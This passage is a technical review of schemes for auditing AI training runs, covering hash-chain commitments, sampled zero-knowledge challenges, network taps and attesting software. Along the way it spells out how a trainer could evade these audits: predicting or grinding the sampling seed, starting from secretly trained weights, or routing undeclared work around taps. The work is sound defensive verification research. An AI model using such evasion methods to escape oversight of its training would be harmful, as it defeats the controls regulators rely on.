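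The paper is inconsistent about what happens next. In its main description, W<sub>1</sub> is the first link of the record, so training would continue from there. In the formal definition, the initial step is separate, and the ordinary steps begin again from W<sub>0</sub>. One extra step on a small batch would hardly affect the finished model, but an exact record has to follow one version or the other.

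### What a smaller batch saves

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. For the initial proof they suggest a batch of only 128 samples, which they say would still run every code path and would reduce the cost proportionally, to about $1,000. They don't show the calculation, but 128 is one-sixteenth of the 2,048 tokens in their cost table, and one-sixteenth of $14,000 is $875.

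The same table contradicts the proportional saving. It counts constraints, the small equations that a proof system uses to represent a computation. One multiplication followed by one addition takes about 90 constraints. To keep the total manageable, the auditor checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries in the result of a matrix product. The number of constraints for each entry depends on how many terms the trainer added up to get it. The auditor still checks 4,605 entries when the batch is small, so a smaller batch reduces the number of constraints only where it makes the sums shorter.

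One of the matrix products in each attention layer uses a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights. In the forward pass, each entry of the result is a sum of 16,384 terms. Each entry in the gradient of the inputs is also a sum of 16,384 terms. But the gradient of a weight adds up contributions from every token in the batch, so with m tokens it has m terms. The cost of checking all three products is therefore

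90 × 4,605 × (16,384 + 16,384 + m)

and only the last term depends on the size of the batch.

A real training step uses far more than 2,048 tokens. The paper estimates the resources needed to audit a run of 100,000 steps. If that run used 15.6 trillion tokens, each step would use about 156 million. Even with a million steps, each would use 15.6 million.

| Tokens in the batch | Constraints for this layer's product | Estimated cost of proving the whole step |
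|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.36 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $13,600 |
| 2,048 (the paper's table) | 1.44 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $14,000 |
| 262,144 (128 sequences of 2,048 tokens) | 1.22 × 10<sup>11</sup> | $65,000 |
| 15.6 million | 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | $3.1 million |
| 156 million | 6.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | $31 million |

The last column uses the same formula for all seven matrix products in each of the model's 126 layers. The other costs and the price per constraint are unchanged from the paper.

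Cutting the batch from 2,048 tokens to 128 makes this product only about 6% cheaper to check, and the whole step less than 3% cheaper. If the 128 samples are full sequences, as the description of the initial proof suggests, the proof costs several times more than $14,000. The most favorable reading is that the batch is a single text of 128 tokens. Attention would then be cheaper too, because its cost depends on sequence length, but the total would still be about $10,500. The $14,000 estimate is for a sampled check. If the proof instead checked every entry of every product, its cost would fall in proportion to the batch size.

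A small batch is still a good idea, because the $14,000 covers only 2,048 tokens rather than a real training step. Proving a step on 128 full sequences costs about 98% less than proving one on 15.6 million tokens. Even at $65,000, the initial proof would cost less than 0.1% of a $100 million run. The error matters more for full-step challenges during the run, which must use the real batches.

An auditor may be able to check a large batch with less computation. Each chip computes its share of the weight gradient from a small part of the batch, and the chips then add up their shares. The auditor could check a random selection of the shares and then the final addition. But the trainer would have to commit to every share, and the selection could miss false shares if there were only a few.

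### What the first step leaves open

At the estimated price, the initial proof checks only a sample of the entries in each product. Sampling 4,605 entries per product would almost certainly catch a deviation that affects 1% of the entries, but it would have about a 63% chance of missing one that affects only one entry in 10,000.

A small batch may not exercise every code path. Libraries may use a different algorithm for matrices of a different shape, so the initial step might test GPU programs that the rest of the run doesn't use. Some code may run only later, such as the code that changes the learning rate halfway through training. The specification also fixes the batch size and the dimensions of each matrix product, so the trainer would have to declare the small batch as a special case.

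The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero, and Adam normally corrects for this, so its first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Two versions of Adam that average over different lengths of time would therefore produce nearly the same W<sub>1</sub>. Their optimizer states would differ, so the proof has to cover the optimizer state as well as the weights. The formal definition includes that state in the commitment for each step.

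The most important limitation of the initial proof is that a trainer can run the committed code once to produce it, then switch to something else at the second step. The proof also doesn't show how many steps follow or what data they use. It is useful mainly because it comes early. If the specification doesn't match an honest trainer's code, both sides find out before the trainer has spent $100 million on a run that it cannot prove.

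### Whether the starting weights are fresh

The initial proof works for any starting weights, including weights that are already trained. A trainer could secretly train a model on forbidden data, commit to the result as W<sub>0</sub>, and then follow the declared procedure exactly. Every later check would still pass. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer might start from trained weights to hide data or computing, or to save money by copying somebody else's model.

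Testing whether W<sub>0</sub> looks random is not enough, because such tests are loose and a cheater can design weights that pass. The rule proposed by Shavit, that starting weights must come from a known random generator and a short seed, is stronger because it allows an exact comparison. Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d<sub>1</sub>) ‖ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ‖ … ‖ H(d<sub>a</sub>) ‖ r )

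Here d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>a</sub> are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different seed, so the trainer can't alter the dataset afterward and keep the same run. The auditor needs only the hashes of the examples to recompute s.

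Outsiders have already carried out exact checks of this kind on public models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a public collection of language models whose checkpoints come without the training settings. For each run examined, one seed reproduced the starting weights exactly, and checking this required no training. The other seeds tried reproduced only the normalization weights, which all start at one whatever the seed.

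A trainer might still search for a random seed from which honest training ends at a model it has already made. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this is extremely hard. The units within a layer of a neural network can be reordered, along with their connections, without affecting what the network does. A layer with 1,000 units has about 10<sup>2,567</sup> such orderings. Training does not favor any ordering, so a random start is equally likely to end in any of them, and the cheater needs a specific one. The argument assumes that the final weights for different orderings are far apart, which is not always true. In a single-layer linear model, for example, every start leads to nearly the same weights. Choi and colleagues leave open which assumptions would make the argument rigorous.

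These checks reveal the starting weights to the auditor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a version that keeps them private to a future upgrade. Engineers would first have to agree on exactly how to turn random bits into weights, round them and store them. The private version might not need much computation, because weights from an earlier run would differ from the generator's output almost everywhere, so a proof could check a random sample. If at least 5% of the weights were wrong, 100 random checks would find an error with probability above 99%. Sampling requires a generator that can produce any one weight without producing the others, and it would not reliably catch a change to only a few weights.

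Some runs, such as fine-tuning, legitimately start from trained weights. The trainer should then commit to the final weights of an earlier verified run, so that an auditor can trace the model back to a random initialization and count the compute used in every stage.

### Committing after free exploration

Committing to a run in advance requires the trainer to know already what it wants to run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) object in *SciCheck* that this is rarely the case in scientific work, because researchers usually settle on an architecture and settings by trying them out. Committing at the outset would force them either to fix a procedure before knowing whether it works or to write a description too vague to check.

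In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the researcher first experiments freely and keeps no official record. When a candidate is ready, the researcher posts a "blueprint" with the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure for one training run, and only then carries out the run to be verified. If the run fails the check or the model isn't good enough, the researcher goes back to experimenting and posts another blueprint. A public ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, so failed attempts stay visible, but it doesn't record the experiments between them. Nguyen and colleagues state that they don't verify how the researcher arrived at a blueprint.

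This is reasonable for checking a scientific result, where the question is whether the described procedure was used. A regulator may care just as much about the unrecorded experiments, which could use more computing than the final run. The blueprint also doesn't fix the starting weights, so a trainer could carry over weights from those experiments. The commitment by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does fix the starting weights, but a trainer could still carry over weights in this way unless someone checks where they came from.

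If training becomes unstable during a long run and the trainer has to change the procedure, the old hash will no longer match it. The trainer could then publish a new commitment on the ledger that starts from the latest checkpoint and refers to the old commitment. Both would stay on the ledger, and the auditor would add up the computing done under both. The new procedure would also need its own initial proof.

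## Recording the run as it happens

The initial proof covers only one step. To make the later steps checkable too, the trainer publishes a short commitment after each one, before it knows which steps the auditor will check. It also keeps the data it needs to prove what it committed to.

### The hash chain and the audit seed

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, these commitments form a hash chain. Let h be the value that the trainer published before the run, C<sub>t</sub> a Merkle root covering everything it records at step t, and n<sub>t</sub> the network tap's hash of the traffic during that step. The links of the chain are

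A<sub>0</sub> = H(h)

A<sub>t</sub> = H(A<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ C<sub>t</sub> ‖ n<sub>t</sub> ‖ t)

Each link depends on all the earlier ones. If the trainer later altered one number from step 500, C<sub>500</sub> would change, and so would A<sub>500</sub> and every link after it. When the run ends after step T, the auditor signs h, T and A<sub>T</sub> together. Any later change to the record can then be detected, because anyone can recompute the chain and compare its last link with the signed value.

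The auditor must keep the audit seed secret until then:

1. Before the run, the auditor picks a random seed and publishes a commitment to it, so that it cannot switch to another seed later.
2. During the run, the trainer publishes its commitments and the chain grows by one link per step.
3. After the last step, the auditor signs the end of the chain.
4. The auditor opens the seed. A public function turns it into a list of steps, layers and individual entries to check.
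5. The trainer proves that those parts are correct.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the seed selects 500 of them. A trainer that knew the seed from the start could compute those 500 honestly, falsify the other 99,500 and pass every time, whereas one that didn't know it would almost certainly fail even if it falsified only 1% of the steps. Even if the trainer learned the seed with only 10,000 steps to go, it could falsify nearly all of those steps, because it would not yet have committed to their results.

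### What the trainer hashes at each step

While training continues, a second program on each GPU builds Merkle trees over six tensors (arrays of numbers) in every layer. These are the layer's input and output, and attention's queries, keys, values and output. For Llama 3.1 405B and a batch of 2,048 tokens, the keys and values take up 4 megabytes each and the other four tensors 67 megabytes each. The total is about 275 megabytes per layer, or 35 gigabytes for all 126 layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an optimized program would slow training by 0.5–1.5% and a simpler one by 1.6–3.3%.

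With a realistic batch of 15.6 million tokens, the six tensors would total about 266 terabytes, or 16 gigabytes for each of 16,384 chips. The percentage slowdown should stay about the same, because the training computation also grows with the number of tokens. At the paper's assumed hashing speed of 80–120 gigabytes per second, hashing takes 2–4% as long as training if each chip performs 400 trillion training operations per second. More than half of the hashing would have to overlap with other work to bring the slowdown into the estimated range.

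It is unclear whether Poseidon, the hash function used in the trainer's trees, can run at the 80–120 gigabytes per second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give. They describe the program behind that figure only as a hashing program for the H100, and they write that some other types of chip hash less than 1 gigabyte per second with Poseidon. Checking Poseidon inside a zero-knowledge proof takes about a hundredth of the computation that SHA-256 does, but Poseidon is much slower to compute on ordinary hardware.

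All six tensors come from the forward pass. To challenge a layer's backward pass, the auditor also needs commitments to the gradients that enter and leave the layer. To challenge an update, it needs commitments to the weight gradients, the new weights and the optimizer state. The 35-gigabyte estimate leaves out all of these, although the paper's worked example, a toy network on two machines, publishes commitments to gradients and new weights, and the paper's formal definition includes the optimizer state.

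| Data to hash | Batch of 2,048 tokens | Batch of 15.6 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Six forward tensors per layer | 35 GB | 266 TB |
| One gradient per layer boundary | 8.5 GB | 64 TB |
| Weight gradients, at 2 bytes each | 810 GB | 810 GB |
| New weights, at 2 bytes each | 810 GB | 810 GB |
| Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each | 3.2 TB | 3.2 TB |

For the small batch, the missing items are far larger than the six tensors, but for a realistic batch, the boundary gradients add only about a quarter to the tensors' total size and everything else adds about 2%. The trainer could save about a quarter by hashing each layer boundary only once, since one layer's output is the next layer's input. The omission therefore probably doesn't invalidate the overhead estimate, but a trainer that recorded only the six tensors could not answer challenges to the backward pass.

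The record made during training omits some intermediate results. FlashAttention doesn't write its table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory, so the trainer can't hash it. To save time, the trainer also waits to hash some results inside the feed-forward part of each layer until it reruns a challenged step. The auditor should choose which entries of these delayed results to check only after the trainer has committed to the results. In the paper's formal version, the seed has already determined which entries will be checked by that point, so a cheater would know which ones it could safely falsify.

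### Storing the data behind the hashes

Once the auditor signs the hashes, the trainer can't change them, but it still needs the underlying data to answer a challenge. It has to keep the weights, but it doesn't have to store hundreds of terabytes of tensors for every step, because it can recompute them exactly from the weights and the batch. Each snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call modest compared with the storage that a frontier cluster already has.

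Those figures cover only the weights. To prove an update made with Adam, the trainer also needs the two running averages, which increase each snapshot to about 4 terabytes and the 100-step total to about 405 terabytes. At the speed assumed above, the Llama run would take about 67 days, so if it had 100,000 steps, 100 of them would cover only about an hour and a half.

If the auditor can challenge any step after the run ends, the simplest solution is to keep every snapshot. The weights from 100,000 steps would fill 81 petabytes, and the full snapshots about 405 petabytes. The paper puts the cost of storing 81 terabytes at about $50,000 a year. At that rate, storing the weights alone would cost about $50 million a year.

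The trainer could instead save a checkpoint every N steps and replay from the nearest one before the challenged step. This is similar to OVIG's approach for outsourced fine-tuning, but here the replay has to be bit-exact, so the trainer must commit to everything that affects it and not only to the weights. On average, a challenge means replaying (N − 1)/2 extra steps. Liu and Sharma express the average cost per training step as

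γ/N + p × ε × (N − 1)/2

where γ is the cost of saving a checkpoint, ε is the cost of replaying one step and p is the fraction of steps that the auditor challenges. The cost is lowest when N = √(2γ/(pε)). If saving a checkpoint costs as much as running a step, and the auditor challenges 500 of 100,000 steps, the best spacing is about 20 steps. Saving and replaying then each cost about 5% as much as the run, and the 5,000 checkpoints fill about 20 petabytes. Saving less often would need less storage but more replay. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, storage falls to about 4 petabytes, but the trainer might have to replay a quarter of the run.

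A third possibility is to audit the run in windows, so that the trainer can delete old data during the run. Before each window starts, the auditor commits to a new seed. When the window ends, the auditor signs the chain up to that point and reveals the seed, which selects the parts the trainer must prove before a deadline. With 500 challenges spread over windows of 100 steps, only about every second window would contain a challenged step. The trainer could set aside the snapshots needed for that step and delete the rest, which matters because proving a full step takes hours. But the auditor would have to be ready every hour and a half for two months. The mathematical guarantee that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for a single signature at the end also does not automatically apply to windows.

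Under any of these arrangements, a trainer that can't open a challenged commitment fails the audit. The auditor doesn't pick another step instead, because a cheater could then delete the data for every false step and blame a broken disk whenever the auditor selected one. In the windowed version, late proofs and failed replays also count as failures. Honest trainers need reliable backups, since losing the data for just 0.1% of steps would give them about a 39% chance of failing an audit with 500 challenges.

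Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also list an unopened seed as a reason for rejecting a window, so an auditor could make an honest trainer fail by withholding the seed. They allow a public source of random numbers instead, which would avoid this problem if both sides agreed on it in advance.

### An independent record from the network

A trainer could compute the declared run on part of its cluster, publish a perfect record of it, and use the remaining machines for an undeclared run. It could also do the declared work in another building. Every proof would still pass, because a proof doesn't show which machines did the work.

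Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the auditor to install network taps on the cables between machines. A tap copies the traffic, removes details that vary from run to run (such as packet sequence numbers), and builds a Merkle tree over the rest. If training is bit-exact and the communication settings are fixed, a replay should produce the same remaining bytes, so the trainer can use it to rebuild the tree.

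In the paper's toy example, one machine computes the first layer and sends the result to another machine, which computes the second layer. The trainer commits to the first layer's output, and the tap hashes the message. If the auditor challenges one entry, the trainer must prove that the same value appears in its own tree and at the right place in the tap's tree. A cheater would have to send a false value over the cable during the run to get it through this check.

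The tap's hashes use a secret key so that the auditor can't use them to confirm guesses about the traffic. The auditor therefore has to install the tap without learning its key. In the basic version of the design, the key belongs to the trainer's side, and the paper doesn't cover a tap that is compromised or rigged to help the trainer.

As a stopgap, the trainer could use a network card with its own processor, which signs its hashes and proves which firmware it is running. Existing clusters can use such cards, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the firmware. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card is also too slow for a full 400-gigabit link, which carries up to 50 gigabytes per second, because it can compute SHA-256 hashes for only about 10. Purpose-built taps should be faster, although the paper's figure of more than 100 gigabytes per second is only a design target. MIRI's *De-risking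 Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports prototype taps from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still list an open, formally verified tap that can hash at 400 gigabits per second as an unsolved problem.

Taps and network cards don't capture traffic inside a machine. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs in a server exchange partial results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, so these results never reach the network. NVIDIA's existing security features for GPUs lack both the interface and the speed to record this traffic.

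The trainer's six tensors also overlap little with what the tap records. In fully sharded data parallelism, machines mainly send each other weights and gradients, and the six tensors include neither. The trainer has to commit to weights and gradients too, so that more of its record can be compared with the tap's.

Even then, nobody can reliably work out which bytes belong to which tensor. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, arranges its messages differently depending on its settings. When chips add up gradients by passing them around a ring, the messages contain partial sums that may not appear in any recorded tensor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest three remedies: a modified NCCL with a documented format, a small program that gives the tap a standardized copy of each message, or an official verification mode from NVIDIA. The auditor would also need an independent way to check which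 connection carries which data, because the trainer's own software decides this. The paper lists this mapping among the three problems on which its 36-month timetable mainly depends.

### Taps at the edge of the cluster

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, instead puts the taps on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps hash groups of packets without interpreting them. The trainer stores the original traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes is supposed to represent. If the trainer can't produce the data behind a challenged hash, it fails the challenge.

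The design uses replay instead of zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya treats as a backup until they mature. The trainer sends the challenged data to an isolated facility inside its own data center. There, at least three separately sourced computing systems, including one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party, repeat the computation. The facility releases a result only if their results match. This avoids the heavy computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, but the trainer's secrets pass through a computer that the auditor controls, so the facility must be extremely well isolated.

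Cankaya also addresses the trainer's fear that the auditor's tap might leak secrets. A glass splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the tap sends, and the trainer recomputes the hashes to check that the tap has sent nothing else. A device under the trainer's control then resends the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing. Another splitter lets the auditor confirm that the trainer hasn't changed the hashes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out such a tap for all data entering and leaving a data center.

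Taps at the edge of the cluster suit inference, because users' requests and the model's answers have to cross it. During training, most of the important traffic stays inside. Cankaya writes that monitoring a training run would require either a perimeter that might have to enclose the whole cluster or taps on the internal networks. Traffic on those networks is so heavy that the taps would probably have to record random samples of it. But the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends on complete records from these links. Taps on a perimeter around the whole cluster could record the data going in and the weights coming out, but would provide no independent evidence about the individual training steps.

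*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* drops the requirement for an exact match. Its auditor records commitments to encrypted traffic, picks an output at random, and measures how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. The better the prediction, the less information about an undeclared job's results could leave the cluster hidden in that output.

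### Training Witnesses

The system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 needs no special hardware, and they have tested it on real training runs. A program on the trainer's own machine, the attesting program, keeps the record. At each update, it does the following:

1. It hashes the batch, the optimizer state and a compressed form of the weights.
2. After the update, it hashes the new optimizer state and the compressed new weights.
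3. It then makes a random draw, based on these hashes and on secret values that it holds, to decide whether to check the update. In the main tests, it checked 1% of updates.
4. If the draw selects the update, the program reruns it from the same starting state with the committed training code and compares the results.

The program also links each record to the previous one and signs it with a single-use key. The program makes the draw immediately, so the trainer doesn't have to store months of snapshots.

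To compress a weight matrix θ, the program multiplies it by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the product. Suppose one row of θ has three weights and Q has a single column, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The row becomes the number (2w<sub>1</sub> + 2w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>)/3. Changing any one weight changes this number, so a cheater can hide a change only by altering at least two weights whose effects cancel, for example by raising w<sub>1</sub> by 1 and lowering w<sub>2</sub> by 1. If Q has l columns, a hidden change must affect at least l + 1 weights in the row.

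When the program reruns an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight directly. If the projection misses a change to the weights, the program can catch it only if the change affects that weight. If such a change alters 1% of the weights and the program checks 1% of updates, it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the change at any one update. The formal guarantee against such changes is weak, so the case for the projection depends more on experiments. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its behavior on chosen texts while keeping the projection the same. The projection detected every altered model they report.

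The system slowed the 2-billion-parameter run by up to 19% and increased memory use on the run's two GPUs by up to 11%. Liu and Sharma also tested it by secretly replacing, adding or removing training sequences. When they did this at rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, checking 1% of updates caught the changes almost every time.

Those changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If the data are wrong in 300 updates, the chance of checking none of them is about 5%. If a cheater fits all its undeclared data into 10 updates, that chance rises to about 90%.

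The greatest weakness is that the attesting program runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to protect the secret values, and they assume that the trainer can't alter the program, imitate it or extract working parts of it. A trainer that obtained the signing keys could sign a record of a run that never happened. A trainer that could predict the draws could make small changes to a false update until it wouldn't be selected for checking. At a 1% checking rate, the first attempt would usually work.

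Liu and Sharma did only limited security testing and did not commission a full professional audit. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to forge a valid record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They suggest that a zero-knowledge system could replace the disguised program, but the reported speeds are for the disguised version. They have built a public leaderboard where researchers can submit verified runs, and the disguised program's modest protection may be adequate there. A government hiding a forbidden training run would have much more reason to break the software, and could spend months trying on its own machines.

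## Challenging a step at four depths

After the auditor has signed the end of the hash chain and opened the audit seed, the trainer must prove the selected parts of the record. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one challenge goes as follows:

1. The auditor names a training step, a tensor from that step and some random entries in the tensor, all of which come from the seed.
2. The trainer loads the stored weights for that step and runs the relevant part again. If it didn't keep those weights, it first replays the run from an earlier checkpoint.
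3. The trainer feeds the values behind the chosen entries into a public checking program. The program runs on the trainer's own machines, inside a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs.
4. The program ties each value to a Merkle root that the trainer published during the run.
5. It then checks the arithmetic that connects the values.
6. The trainer sends the auditor a short proof that every check passed.

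Tying the values to their roots stops the trainer from making up numbers after it learns what the auditor wants to see. The arithmetic check catches numbers that were already false when the trainer committed to them. Loading the weights takes seconds, and rerunning the computation takes minutes to hours, depending on how much of the step the challenge covers.

A cheater can defeat the simpler method of picking the entries with a hash of the trainer's own record, which needs no secret seed. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how easily this can be done. Their prototype checks inference rather than training, but its audit has a similar form. The company running the model commits to the values at every boundary between parts of the model, then proves that a random selection of the parts was computed correctly. In one test, a cheater falsified the values at one boundary in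 GPT-2, then kept changing the false values until the hash selected only unaffected parts. With three parts drawn from 25, this took 1.35 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

### A worked example

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a challenge with a two-layer network split across two machines. With small numbers filled in, one training step looks like this:

- **Machine 1, forward.** The input is (3, 1). The layer has two units, with weights (2, −1) and (1, −4). Their outputs are 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 3 − 4 × 1 = −1. The activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (5, 0). Machine 1 sends these two numbers to machine 2.
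- **Machine 2, forward.** Its single unit has weights (0.5, 2) and calculates 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 2.5. ReLU leaves this unchanged.
- **Machine 2, backward.** The correct answer is 2. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient at the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The gradient for the unit's weights is 0.5 × (5, 0) = (2.5, 0). Machine 2 sends 0.5 × (0.5, 2) = (0.25, 1) back to machine 1.
- **Machine 1, backward.** ReLU had set the second unit's output to zero, so no gradient passes through that unit. The gradient for the first unit's weights is 0.25 × (3, 1) = (0.75, 0.25).
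- **Update.** The optimizer subtracts one eighth of each gradient. The first unit's weights change from (2, −1) to (1.90625, −1.03125), and machine 2's weights change from (0.5, 2) to (0.1875, 2).

During the step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of the inputs, outputs, activations, gradients and new weights. The network tap hashes the two messages.

Suppose the auditor challenges the first output on machine 1. The checking program first confirms that the trainer's private specification matches the hash in the opening commitment. It then does the following:

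1. It follows a Merkle path from the input (3, 1) to the published root of the inputs.
2. It follows another path from the weights (2, −1) to the root of the weights at the start of the step.
3. It calculates 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, in the committed order and with the committed rounding. The result must equal the trainer's value, 5, which must also lead to the root of the outputs.
4. It looks up 5 in a table that lists the result of ReLU for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers. The table gives 5, which must lead to the root of the activations.
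5. It works out from the specification where this activation belongs in the message to machine 2. The trainer supplies that piece of the message, and the program ties it to the tap's root. The first 16 bits must be 0100000010100000, which is how the training format stores 5.

A trainer that had published a root for a false output of 6 could not pass. If it supplied 6, the arithmetic check would fail, and if it supplied 5, the Merkle path would not lead to the published root.

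In a full-size layer, unlike in this example, one output can depend on 16,384 inputs and 16,384 weights, and the program has to tie all of them to published roots. In the walk-through by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one path covers a whole row of inputs and another covers a whole column of weights. This is efficient if each leaf of the tree holds a whole row or column. But the backward pass uses the same table of weights with rows and columns swapped, so it needs the weights grouped by row. Opening 16,384 numbers one at a time would take more than 16 times as much computation as the arithmetic. The trainer could publish two trees for the table, one by rows and one by columns, but the paper's estimate of the hashing needed during training doesn't include a second tree.

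### What each party sees

The checking program handles the secret values, but only on the trainer's side. The auditor receives the proof, the roots it refers to and a single bit meaning "pass".

| | Trainer | Checking program | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Everything | Everything, as private input | Its hash |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Everything | The values needed for the challenge | Nothing |
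| The trainer's Merkle roots | Computes and publishes them | Compares values with them | Reads them in the public record |
| The tap's root | Rebuilds it by replay | Compares values with it | Gets it from the tap |

The auditor compares the roots in the proof with the hash chain and the tap's record, then verifies the proof, which should take milliseconds on a laptop.

The positions of the challenged entries could still reveal part of the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these positions among the things the auditor learns. If the auditor draws 4,605 random entries from a table with 16,384 columns, the highest column number will on average be within about four of the true width. The checking program could prevent this leak by deriving the positions from the seed inside the proof, without showing them to the auditor.

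### The four depths

A challenge can cover anything from one operation to a full training step. The third column below gives the paper's estimates of proving time for 1,024 GPUs and a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Challenge depth | What it cross-checks | Estimated proving time | Backward pass with a realistic batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | One committed tensor against the tensor it came from | 20 seconds | 1.8 hours |
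| One layer, forward or backward | The layer's input and output, or the gradients entering and leaving it | 1.8 minutes | 12 hours |
| A chain of six layers | The ends of the chain and every committed boundary between its layers | 11 minutes | 3 days |
| Full step | Every committed value in the step, and the tap's record | 7 hours | 9 weeks |

**One operation** might be a matrix product, an activation function or a normalization. The 20 seconds are for a large matrix product, where the program checks 4,605 random entries. Simpler operations take almost no time. If the tensor also crossed the network, comparing all those entries with the tap's record would add about 9 to 37 seconds, based on the paper's per-unit times.

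Attention counts as one operation because the trainer can't hash its intermediate results. To check one entry of its output, the program must repeat the calculation over the whole sequence, so the estimate allows for checking only 500 entries. An error in 1% of the entries would go undetected with a probability of about 0.7%, compared with 10<sup>−20</sup> for a matrix product.

A challenge to **one layer** links the operations between the layer's committed input and output, with separate challenges for the forward and backward passes. A challenge to **a chain of N layers** takes N times as long. Six layers, for example, might form one pipeline stage, which is the group of layers a trainer assigns to one set of machines. A challenge to **a full step** covers all 126 layers in both directions. The published breakdown of proving time leaves out the optimizer's update, which the proof needs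 to connect one step to the next, but checking a sample of updated weights would add well under 1%.

As with the initial proof, the estimates in the third column assume a batch of only 2,048 tokens. A larger batch of equally long sequences hardly affects forward checks but makes weight gradients much slower to check, so the last column applies the paper's formula to 15.6 million tokens. In that column, the first row is for the weight gradient of one large matrix, and the last row includes the forward pass. Spreading a full-step proof over 16,384 GPUs would cut the paper's 7 hours to about 25 minutes, and the 9 weeks for a realistic batch to about 4 days. Deep backward challenges therefore look impractical for large batches unless the auditor also samples the contributions to each gradient.

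Both time columns assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic for floating-point arithmetic. The best measured comparison comes from Lim and Yong, who used ordinary processors to prove inference by TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Committing to all the boundaries and proving 7 of the model's 47 parts took 277 seconds, and proving all 47 took 1,256 seconds. Their proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, with a context limit of eight tokens and no backward pass. These timings confirm that checking fewer parts saves time, but they don't confirm the estimates for training.

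### How a false input comes to light

When the auditor challenges one operation, they check that its output follows from its input, but they do not check the input itself. Suppose the trainer in the worked example records the activations sent to machine 2 as (6, 0) instead of (5, 0), and then continues honestly. Machine 2's output becomes 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0 = 3. This multiplication passes a challenge because 3 is the correct result for the false input.

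The error appears one operation earlier, where ReLU should have turned 5 into 5. The trainer could avoid this by also recording ReLU's input as 6, but then the multiplication on machine 1 would be wrong. It could falsify the input to that multiplication too, and keep pushing the error back until the trainer reaches the data and starting weights, which it fixed before the run. At least one operation along the way must be false, and the auditor has to challenge that operation to find it.

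The tap makes this kind of falsification harder, because a recorded activation of 6 won't match the message if machine 1 really sent 5.

The number of false operations depends on what the cheater does after changing a value. Lim and Yong point out that changing only the values at one boundary breaks the computations on both sides of it. A cheater who then recomputes everything after the change breaks only one. In training, this recomputation happens automatically if the trainer inserts a false value and continues from there.

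*Verde* (Arun and colleagues) can trace such an error to its source without random sampling if a second party has run the same job. When two trainers report different results, a referee compares their checkpoint hashes to find the first training step where they disagree, then compares hashes for each operation in that step. If the trainers disagree about an operation's input, the referee looks up the output of the operation that should have produced it. If they agree about the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that one operation. With 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, the trainers rerun less than 6% of the job during the dispute. But at least one honest trainer must already have done the whole run, which is the computation that a sampled audit is meant to avoid.

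A deeper challenge also brings the operations that produced an input into the proof, but it isn't always the better use of proving time. If the trainer has falsified one boundary somewhere in the middle of the 126 layers and left the values on both sides alone, six forward checks on randomly chosen layers have about a 9.3% chance of including at least one of the two affected layers. A chain of six consecutive layers takes equally long to prove but has about a 5.8% chance. Separate checks do better because a chain that includes one affected layer often includes the other too, which uses two of its six checks on the same false boundary.

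Depth is more useful in the following situations:

- **Both ends of the chain have independent evidence.** The tap records the message that enters a pipeline stage and the message that leaves it. A proof of the whole stage shows that the committed weights turn one into the other, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the trainer's record of the activations at either end.
- **The trainer didn't commit to the values in between.** The auditor then has no starting point for a shallower check.
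- **The auditor wants to connect the whole step.** Only a full-step challenge follows one batch from the input through the loss and the gradients to the new weights.

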